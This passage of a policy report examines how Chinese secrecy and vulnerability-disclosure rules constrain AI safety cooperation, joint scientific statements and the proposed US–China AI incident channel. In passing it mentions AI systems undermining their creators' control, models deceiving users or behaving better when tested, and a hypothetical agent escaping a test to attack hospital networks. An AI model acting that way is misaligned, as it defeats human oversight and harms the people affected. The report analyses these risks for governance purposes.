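China's legislature amended the underlying Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, according to JETRO's translation, but the 2021 provisions appear unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* records no revision since they took effect, and Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still treats them as current law. The ministry is also still building on them, and in November 2026 its platform and 18 private platforms that collect flaws signed a code of conduct, according to 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

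Experts disagreed from the start about how much harm the ban would do. Schneier's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) argued that it only blocks the trade in cyber weapons, because researchers can still report vulnerabilities to foreign software makers. Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) reported that other experts expected it to discourage research, even by Chinese citizens living overseas. Schneier is right that the ban still allows the most useful disclosure, but it applies to foreign safety institutes as well as to arms dealers.

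### The Log4j case

The best-known test of the rules came within four months. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software does and that companies worldwide had built into their products. The engineer reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. In December the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry.

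The rules allowed the Alibaba Cloud engineer to tell Apache about the flaw, because Apache counted as the software's maker. The Chinese government punished Alibaba Cloud for not reporting the flaw to the government. The case therefore doesn't prove that China punishes researchers for helping foreigners, though people sometimes cite it that way.

It is unclear whether the company had to tell Beijing anything. In Duan and Xie's summary, the two-day duty applies to makers, while the state only encourages others to report. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of how China collects vulnerabilities, is inconsistent on this point. It cites the Log4j case as a sign that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code, but concludes that independent researchers are "not expressly required" to do so.

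Alibaba's several roles may explain the discrepancy. If it had built Log4j into its own products, as many companies had, the flaw was in those products too and the two-day duty applied. According to Chambers, the duty also covers network operators, which include cloud companies. An academic who finds a flaw in software that their university doesn't sell or run would have a better case for not reporting it.

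Other Chinese companies probably didn't study these distinctions closely. The practical lesson was to report a vulnerability to the ministry and the software's maker at the same time, whatever the rules require.

### Where the reports go

Foreign makers and governments worry about what happens to reports after the ministry receives them. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that responds to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares the contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They also include a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong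 University that researches both attack and defence.

The Ministry of State Security also has a more direct source, a separate database called CNNVD, which had 151 partner companies in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies employed at least 1,190 people to look for flaws and handed over at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

This establishes that intelligence officers can see unpatched flaws, which isn't the same as showing that hackers use them. The evidence of use is thinner:

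- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that CNNVD had delayed publishing serious flaws while Chinese hackers used them. This is the strongest evidence, but it predates the 2021 rules.
- In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a "likely" cause. It had less than a year of data.
- CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer that makers weren't receiving the ministry's reports, since a flaw should appear in the database once its maker has released a fix.

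Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with access to the reports would be negligent not to use them to equip their hackers. That is a reasonable guess about how intelligence agencies behave, and a foreign company deciding what to share would be unwise to assume otherwise. Cary and Del Rosso also acknowledge that access may help defenders, because security companies that see reports early can detect attacks before a fix exists.

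China has said little in reply. When Cary and Del Rosso asked CNCERT/CC for comment, it referred them to its press releases page. Officials had defended the rules two years before the study appeared. 看看新闻Knews (2021), a Chinese news outlet, reported the industry ministry's view that the rules give well-meaning hackers legal protection and encourage companies to reward them. An official said the ministry's platform had received reports of nearly 90,000 flaws in its first weeks, but neither point concerns who else can read the reports.

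Foreign makers may receive fewer reports of flaws from China for reasons besides the 2021 rules. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, and the head of the security company Qihoo 360 said that flaws were strategic resources that "should stay in China". American policy also contributed. An Atlantic Council study that Cary and Del Rosso cite found that certain Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after Washington put them on a trade blacklist, a step that predated the Chinese rules.

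### When a model finds the flaw

Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests how good its unreleased model is at hacking by giving it the code of a widely used open-source program. The model finds a serious flaw that nobody knew about. The program's maintainers are in the United States.

The laboratory may tell the maintainers everything, and it has to if it uses the program in one of its own products. The law firm Garrigues points out that a maker that finds a flaw in a component must notify the component's supplier immediately, so in this situation Chinese law requires disclosure to foreigners. The laboratory must also report the flaw to the ministry within two days, and after Log4j it would be sensible to do so even if none of its products use the program.

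It is not allowed to give the details to a foreign safety institute, because the institute isn't the program's maker. This applies even to CAISI, which would be an obvious place to send evidence that a model can find unknown flaws, since its parent body, NIST, runs the American public database of software flaws.

A participant in a dialogue is in the same position as the institute, unless the participant represents the maker. A Chinese engineer could lawfully describe a flaw in Chrome to a Google security engineer in private, but not to the whole group.

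The harder question is how much the laboratory can say without giving "details". The provisions don't settle this, so some of these answers are only probable:

| What the laboratory might disclose | To the maker | To a foreign institute or dialogue partner |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details of the unpatched flaw | Yes | No |
| The fact that a named program has an unpatched flaw | Yes | Probably not |
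| The number and severity of flaws found, without naming products | Yes | Probably, under these provisions |
| The flaw, once it is public and fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Working attack code | Probably, to demonstrate the flaw | Risky even after the fix, because of the ban on attack tools |

These answers concern only the 2021 provisions. The rules on intelligence and trade secrets still apply.

Z.ai's public ledger suggests that at least one company considers it safe to publish totals. The ledger rates 1,097 of its 2,436 flaws critical or high in severity, but only 53 are public. These include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser. Several of the 53 have CNNVD numbers, but a number doesn't show when or how a flaw reached the database, so it isn't evidence that Chinese intelligence heard about the flaw first. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNNVD's published entries can all be matched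 to information already public elsewhere.

A foreign institute that reads the ledger can see that the model is probably dangerous, but can't check about 98% of the evidence. The law is only part of the reason, because careful researchers everywhere keep unpatched flaws from outsiders, and an American laboratory would probably withhold most of the same details. But the American laboratory can make exceptions. For example, Microsoft warns trusted partners in many countries about serious flaws shortly before it releases the fixes. Chinese law doesn't let the finder of a flaw give foreigners this kind of early warning.

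Chinese laboratories can avoid most of the problem by testing models on flaws that already have a fix, as ExploitBench does. They could then discuss the results without breaking the ban. But a model's training data may include descriptions of old flaws, so finding a new one is better proof of skill.

Chinese testers who use a foreign model face another problem, which the drafters probably did not expect in 2021. If an American company's model finds a flaw while running on the company's servers, the details are on those servers before the tester has read them. It is unclear whether the tester has then "provided" them to an overseas organisation.

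### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

An AI service runs on ordinary software, so a bug that lets a stranger read other users' conversations is plainly a product vulnerability. A weakness in the AI model itself, such as a jailbreak, is harder to classify.

The duties in the provisions suit ordinary bugs, which a maker can verify and fix before telling customers to update, better than jailbreaks. A developer can often block one wording of a jailbreak while many others still work. Chinese institutions also publish jailbreak tests of Chinese models in English, which suggests that not everyone involved thinks each successful prompt must be reported to the ministry and kept from foreigners. A model's tendency to deceive users or to behave better during tests is even less like a software vulnerability, because it can occur without an attacker.

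Officials seem to be moving towards a broader view, however. CNNVD opened a national database of AI vulnerabilities in April 2026, according to Venustech, a Chinese security company that helps to run it. In August a vice-minister of industry promised to build and use a database of flaws in AI products, Cover News reported. Neither announcement defined what belongs in its database. If officials decide that jailbreaks do, a Chinese scientist who discovers one in an American model could still tell its developer, but not a British institute that tests the model. Foreign developers would also have the same worry about jailbreaks as they already do about software flaws, because the Ministry of State Security runs CNNVD.

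### Fixing open-source software together

The former US officials in Kimmel's survey considered the use of new AI models to fix open-source software an unusually promising subject for official talks. Both countries depend on the same open-source programs, and neither gains much from leaving them open to criminals. But the work would require close cooperation, according to Kimmel, and the 2021 rules make that difficult.

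In a joint project, a Chinese engineer could report new flaws to a program's maintainers but not to the American engineers on the project. The Americans could legally share more, but would have good reason not to. If they told a Chinese company about an unpatched flaw in a program it used in its products, the company would have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days, and the Ministry of State Security might see it before anyone had written a fix.

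AI makes this more pressing. Z.ai's ledger alone lists more flaws than CNNVD required all its partner companies together to supply in a year. Chinese state media also say the search for flaws is shifting from manual to automated work (Economic Daily, September 2026). Volunteers maintain many of the affected programs and can't fix thousands of flaws quickly, so the flaws stay secret, and useful to attackers, for longer.

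The simplest joint project would have each side report its findings directly to the maintainers and share with the other only methods, flaws that are already public, and tools for writing fixes. This would be lawful in China and still useful. It wouldn't help when a flaw is so dangerous that hospitals or power companies need a warning before a fix exists. The provisions allow early publication in such a case, but only after the finder has assessed the risk with the maker and reported to the industry and police ministries, which then decide what to release. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to warn Washington privately would have to persuade its own government to send the warning, perhaps through the proposed incident channel.

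## Chinese scientists in international assessments and joint statements

Chinese researchers can discuss a software flaw with foreigners once it is public. International scientific assessments are likewise based on published research, so Chinese scientists can take part without revealing secrets. But the authors learn about unreleased models and internal accidents only from those who choose to publish that information.

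Chinese scientists contribute to two international assessments, the *International AI Safety Report* and the reports of a new United Nations panel. They have also helped write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities, and the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

### How the Chinese members are chosen

Governments nominate the panel that comments on drafts of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The list of members, updated in July 2025, names Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation as China's nominee. Bengio, the chair, appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. The advisers for the second edition include two Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The 18 industry reviewers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver, but no company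 from mainland China. It is unclear whether anyone asked one to review the report.

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and that the members serve in a personal capacity. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, an expert in cloud computing, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Serving in a personal capacity doesn't exempt Song and Wang from Chinese secrecy law.

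The United States has been a more reluctant participant than China. A US Commerce Department lawyer sat on Bengio's advisory panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition doesn't name the United States among the nominating countries. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 over American objections. Two of the panel's members are nonetheless American.

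The conveners of IDAIS bring together people they consider important, and no government nominates participants. The Chinese share has grown. According to the lists IDAIS published, four signatories of the first statement, in 2023, worked in China. In Shanghai in July 2025, 15 of the 32 signatories did, including two from a research academy under the industry ministry. A few of them came from companies. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing in 2024, and a co-founder of the AI developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements.

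The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference in April 2025. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhang Ya-Qin were on its planning committee, along with Bengio and Stuart Russell. The text sorts open research problems into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It poses the least difficulty for scientists with secrets to keep, because they can agree that a problem is important without revealing their employers' progress on it.

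The same few people appear in several of these bodies. Yao and Zhang helped found IDAIS, and they advise on Bengio's report. Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Bengio has a role in all four bodies. Agreement among the bodies is therefore weaker evidence of a wide scientific consensus than agreement among four separate groups would be. The UN panel does more to bring in new people, since neither Song nor Wang signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

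### Rules on evidence and disagreement

Both assessments have written procedures. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes those for the first edition of Bengio's report, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the UN panel's. The joint statements are less formal.

| Body | Evidence | Confidential material | Disagreement |
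|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Scientific literature, not all of it peer-reviewed | No procedure for using it as evidence | The chair decides. Under the 2024 rules, panel members can have differing views noted in footnotes or an appendix |
| UN panel | Existing research, on non-military AI only | No procedure for using it as evidence | Members need only agree broadly and don't have to endorse every point |
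| IDAIS | Whatever participants are willing to cite | The organisers publish the statement, not the discussions | People who disagree need not sign |
| Singapore Consensus | Proposals for research | Not needed | The text keeps to points of broad agreement |

The 2024 rules require an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". This exception lets governments keep some matters out of public view, but it doesn't provide a way to submit classified test results.

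The UN panel's rule gives Chinese members some protection at home. The panel reports a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. The panel also warns that concentrated AI power could help authoritarian governments. Song and Wang can serve on a panel that publishes such findings without personally endorsing them.

A missing signature is harder to interpret. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue, which the laboratory co-hosted, but is not listed as a signatory. Zhou may have disagreed with the text, lacked permission to sign or left early.

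The General Assembly resolution that created the panel bans military subjects. The ban spares both the Chinese and the American members the questions they would find hardest to answer. It also means the panel can't assess the danger of accidental war, the main concern of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

### What a reviewer can't correct

Suppose a draft assessment says that Chinese models are a year behind American ones at cyberattacks, but a Chinese adviser knows of an unreleased model that has caught up. The adviser can't lawfully tell the writers, and even asking them to soften the sentence might reveal the secret. The safest course is to say nothing, so the mistake appears in a report that lists the adviser as a contributor. An American adviser who has signed a company's confidentiality agreement would also have to keep quiet, though the likely penalty would be a lawsuit or a lost job.

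An adviser can still help a great deal with material that is already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 1,451 references, but its authors can't have searched everything published in Chinese. An adviser who points them to a good Chinese study they missed improves the assessment at almost no legal risk.

Evidence about unreleased models has to come from the developers. Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition with a list of recent developments, and several of them are known mainly because companies published something:

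- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyberattacks.
- Twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

If the developers had kept their test results private, the authors would have known only that the models had new safeguards. The United Nations panel similarly complains that regulators mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". It adds that developers set their own danger thresholds without outside verification.

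### How much of the evidence is Chinese?

Very little of the evidence on dangerous capabilities in the UN panel's report comes from Chinese institutions. The panel cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that developers now hold back models that exceed a risk threshold. Its account of dangerous cyber capabilities is based on Anthropic's Mythos model and on the experience of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after using such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The section on why AI is hard to test draws on 17 sources, including work from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testers. None is from a Chinese company or state laboratory, though some of the academic papers may have co-authors in China.

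In its account of open-source AI, the panel cites the technical papers on Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and credits Chinese developers with strongly boosting open models. It therefore treats these developers mainly as a source of useful models, while most of its detailed evidence of danger is about American models. A reader could wrongly conclude that the danger comes mostly from American models.

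Secrecy law can't fully explain this imbalance. Shanghai AI Laboratory had already published English-language tests of Chinese models for cyberattacks and deception, and the panel could have cited them in the same passages. The panel may not have known of these tests, or may have preferred evidence about the most capable models, which were American. It acknowledges that testing is concentrated in a few countries and languages.

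The panel also uses a foreign source for computing power, taking China's share of the world's largest AI clusters from a partial survey by Epoch AI. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, must know more than most people about Chinese data centres, but the panel had no better public estimate to use.

A single disclosure can change what an assessment panel can report. The panel reported in July 2026 that the best models scored 83.1% on the CyberGym test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. In August, Z.ai published a slightly higher score for GLM-5.3. The panel can cite that score in its next report without anyone in China having to share information in confidence.

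### What the joint statements ask for

A scientist who signs an IDAIS statement takes a position but doesn't have to disclose any facts about an employer. The Shanghai signatories agreed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The statement gives examples, but signatories don't have to say whether such behavior has occurred in their own laboratories.

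However, the statements ask governments and developers to disclose a good deal. The Beijing statement of March 2024 mainly proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Later statements deal more with how to verify that developers respect such lines. The Venice statement of September 2024, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that developers must prove to "domestic authorities" that they do. The latest statement, from London in April 2026, asks countries to share information about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages.

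The answers below apply the Chinese rules to these requests. Several are only probable, because the statements are brief and the law is vague.

| Request | Who would receive the information | Could someone in China lawfully supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model won't cross red lines (Venice) | The developer's own government | Yes |
| Set up incident reporting (Venice) | Not clearly specified | To Chinese authorities, yes. Their summaries might then be work secrets |
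| Help an international body to verify red lines (Shanghai) | An international body | Published results, yes. Results on an unreleased model need the company's consent and may need state approval |
| Share signs of AI-enabled attacks (London) | Other leading AI countries | Through the government, yes. A company that did so alone would run a risk if the data bore on national security |
| Disclose software vulnerabilities (London) | Not specified | To the product's maker, yes. To a foreign government, not before the flaw is public |
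| Give trusted defenders early access to a model (London) | Vetted security teams | To Chinese teams, usually. For foreign ones, export controls might apply |

The requests that Chinese companies can most easily meet are those to report information to their own government. The drafters don't say they had secrecy law in mind, and respect for national sovereignty would explain the choice just as well. But foreigners would learn only that a Chinese regulator was satisfied. The Venice statement suggests that countries could enforce common standards by denying market access to developers who ignore them. A European regulator that wanted to do this would need to know how the Chinese regulator had tested the model, and Chinese officials might consider those details a work secret.

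The London statement is vaguest about vulnerability disclosure, on which Chinese law has clear rules. One recommendation is headed "Establish information sharing and vulnerability disclosure mechanisms", but the text below discusses only the sharing of threat indicators (signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses it comes from). It doesn't say who should hear about a new flaw first, or whether a government may temporarily keep it secret. A more specific text would have forced the Chinese signatories to criticise their country's rules or refuse to sign. The American signatories might have had trouble too, since the US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use.

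The English and Chinese versions of the statement also define "non-state actors" differently. Both warn that such actors could soon carry out attacks that once required a state. The English text defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on behalf of an intelligence agency fits the English definition but not the Chinese one. The difference may be only a translator's choice, but governments that used the statement as the basis for an agreement would have to resolve it.

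After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists also presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but don't report what, if anything, the officials and executives told the scientists about Chinese models.

### Outside the network of safety institutes

In November 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other governments set up a network of AI safety institutes, which compares testing methods and runs joint tests. China isn't a member. Its counterpart institute, CnAISDA, launched three months later and doesn't test models itself.

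Singer and colleagues give three reasons, none of them secrecy, why CnAISDA might find it hard to work with the Americans. The future of the US institute was uncertain, the Trump administration stressed AI's opportunities over its dangers, and many people in both countries were hawkish about the other. These obstacles concern only one country and are not official reasons for China's absence from the network, but they probably explain much of it. CnAISDA's unclear relationship with the Chinese government can't help either.

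Secrecy wouldn't have prevented Chinese testers from joining the network's first joint test. The test used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which Chinese laboratories could have downloaded as easily as British ones. Much of the network's other work is about method. UK AISI reports that members meeting in San Diego couldn't agree on how flexible a template for outside testers' reports should be, and found that nobody yet knew the best way to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. Chinese institutes could discuss both problems without disclosing unpublished results.

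It would be much harder to include China in tests of unreleased models or tests that use secret questions about biological weapons. Members who now share such material with each other might stop if a Chinese institute joined. CnAISDA's link to the military industry through one of its own members would add to their doubts.

China has some contact with the network's members. Britain's institute helps provide the secretariat for Bengio's report, so its staff handle comments from China's nominee. The head of Singapore's institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements alongside Chinese scientists. These contacts let the two sides compare ideas, but they don't give Chinese testers a chance to run the same test on the same model and find out why the results differ.

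Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), which China hosted in July, supports a central role for the UN and names the scientific panel among the bodies that should help build consensus. The panel describes the safety institutes' network and similar groups as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggests a UN platform where frontier developers, governments and scientists could talk continuously.

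Chinese companies might find it easier to get permission to take part in such a platform than in a network led by Western governments. Their staff would still need clearance to share anything unpublished. American support also looks doubtful. When governments discussed the panel's findings in Geneva in July 2026, the United States took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If American developers stayed away, the platform would lack the companies that now publish most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities.

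## The official US–China talks and the proposed incident channel

The Trump administration has been more willing to discuss AI with Beijing directly than through the United Nations. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Secrecy law should restrict official delegates less than it restricts scientists at a private meeting, because a government can release its own secrets if its leaders want to. But by early December the talks had produced several promises and hardly any public information about either country's AI.

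### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. In a common account, the Americans brought technical experts while China sent diplomats who wanted to complain about export controls. Asia Society is more critical of the American side and says the meeting badly lacked technical expertise. A technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the US delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Americans may well have brought some specialists, but neither delegation came from an institution that tests frontier models.

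Beijing's choice of delegates may have determined what they could discuss, regardless of what secrecy law allowed. A diplomat from a regional department can restate China's position on chips without asking anyone, but before describing a test of a Chinese model, they would have to get the results, and permission to use them, from another institution.

Kimmel notes that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control that year, and in November 2024 the presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this happened because the channel depended on generalists in the White House and the State Department rather than on a permanent institution with authority over frontier models.

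Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced government talks on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement. Details were still scarce when Kimmel wrote in September.

### Six days in September

The talks restarted on 20 September as part of a trade negotiation. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of the two countries' economic consultations.

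Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system through which it and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the meeting and that Beijing had not immediately said whether it accepted the proposal.

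Both governments endorsed the channel on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The statement included the incident channel, an AI dialogue in November and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It also claimed that the leaders had agreed to prefer the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials and state media have continued to use the ordinary term for AI.

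Beijing was vague about who would attend. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would take part. According to Beijing Daily, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department. The newspaper's brief report does not name the department.

People on the Chinese negotiating side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a state-media commentary account, that they had been very short of time in September and had left the specific issues for November. The account expected the two sides to begin with definitions, such as what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report.

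### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel.

The mood then worsened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The same day, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to Jiemian.

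Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. Under one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and under the other, no "major military operation" begins without a human. The first would apply to every shot from an automated air-defence gun, while the second might apply only to the order that starts a campaign.

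Xi took a more general position, calling for the two countries to address the technology's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Agreeing to this did not require either leader to disclose anything about a real system.

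It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place or been cancelled. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Neither government had published a definition of a serious incident or a procedure for the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

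### What a warning would have to contain

If an agent built on a Chinese company's unreleased model broke out of a test and began attacking hospital networks in several countries, American officials would want to know which model it was, what it had done, whether anyone had contained it, and which software others should patch. They would also want assurance that nobody in Beijing had ordered the attack.

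Neither government has published a procedure for clearing such a warning. The table is based on the ordinary Chinese rules, so its entries on who could release the information and how quickly are estimates.

| Part of the warning | Who in China could probably release it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The company, if the model is an ordinary commercial product. For a classified project, the department responsible for it, and for a military system, the armed forces | Hours for a commercial model. Possibly weeks for a classified one, unless a senior leader steps in |
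| What it did | The government, using the company's logs. A company that sent them abroad itself could be supplying "intelligence" | A day or two for a short description. Longer for full logs, or if the agent also entered a Chinese state network |
| Whether anyone has contained it | The company's regulator, once it has checked with the engineers | Hours, but the answer may soon be out of date |
| What others should patch | The company can tell the software's maker. Early publication needs the industry and police ministries | Immediately to the maker. Unknown for a foreign government |
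| That nobody ordered the attack | The national leadership or a ministry that speaks for it | Minutes to send, but perhaps days to establish |

The fourth item is the most awkward because of the 2021 ban on sharing unpatched flaws. Chinese authorities could pass on the details themselves, but they would be giving a rival government a working way into computers, including Chinese ones. American officials would hesitate to share such details for the same reason.

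The official deadlines for classification are far too long for an emergency, since an AI agent could do most of its damage over the first weekend. A ruling on whether a finding is secret could take four weeks if the finding isn't on any list, and permission to share a secret with foreigners is a separate step.

These deadlines are for routine cases, however, and a senior leader could presumably order a warning within an hour of hearing the news. The longer delay would probably come earlier, as the news passed from the engineers to their managers, then to a regulator and on to the leadership. At each step someone must decide how much to pass on. Waiting for instructions is legally safer for an official than releasing too much to foreigners, which may break secrecy law. American companies have also disclosed incidents late, even without a comparable law on state secrets.

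Nobody has said publicly who would answer the line in Beijing. The Treasury leads for the American side, but Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, found no Chinese body clearly in charge of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The choice matters for secrecy because the internet regulator might know a lot about chatbots but have no power to release a military secret, while the armed forces might never hear about a failure at a private laboratory.

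The governments also have to agree on when to use the channel. Wang identifies a dispute over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and reports that Beijing wants reciprocity so that Washington can't set the threshold alone. Kimmel describes how a similar problem undermined a 2015 agreement in which both countries promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and they could have the same problem with judging what is "serious".

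Open-weight models pose a further difficulty for the channel. As Bessent has described it, each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the developer may not know, and Beijing would have nothing to report. The channel suits failures inside a laboratory better than misuse of a model that anyone can run.

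Abiri adds that even a perfect notification system works only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful model. That might need more disclosure than a warning about a single failure, because each side would need regular test results to check that the other's developers were following the rules.

### When nobody picked up

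Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon over the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call China's defence minister on the Defense Telephone Link, a line meant for crises, but the Chinese armed forces did not connect the call.

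Secrecy law is a poor explanation for these failures. A Chinese officer could have answered the call, listened to the American explanation or complaint, taken notes and promised to reply later, all without disclosing a secret. More likely, nobody with authority had decided what China's position was, or Beijing wanted to show its anger by refusing to talk. China has refused to talk in protest before. It suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

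In 1999 and 2023, China only had to answer calls on those telephone lines. Under the proposed incident channel, the country whose AI has failed would have to place the call and admit the failure, possibly before anyone else has noticed it. Secrecy could then add to the political reasons for silence, because a caller, unlike someone who only answers, has to decide what to reveal.

A reported American mistake shows that the US has the problem too. Wang retells a CNN story of 18 September, based on four sources, about an analyst in US special operations who used an AI chatbot during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said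 it was not familiar with the matter.

Wang suggests that the story prompted the talks two days later, but neither government has connected the two, and both had been planning AI talks since May. Few American officers would have volunteered to warn China of this incident, since they would have had to admit that they had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a faulty machine summary, and perhaps explain how they gather intelligence at sea. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover such a case, since the model stayed under human control and the harm never happened.

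Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, who is more hopeful, told Lim and Kok that the channel could be the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that the two countries need only admit shared vulnerabilities, not build strategic trust. It would still require named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set it up but wonders whether they will use it. Lim and Kok point out that the plan has no role for companies, whose engineers would usually be the first to know about an incident.

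### What thirteen people expected

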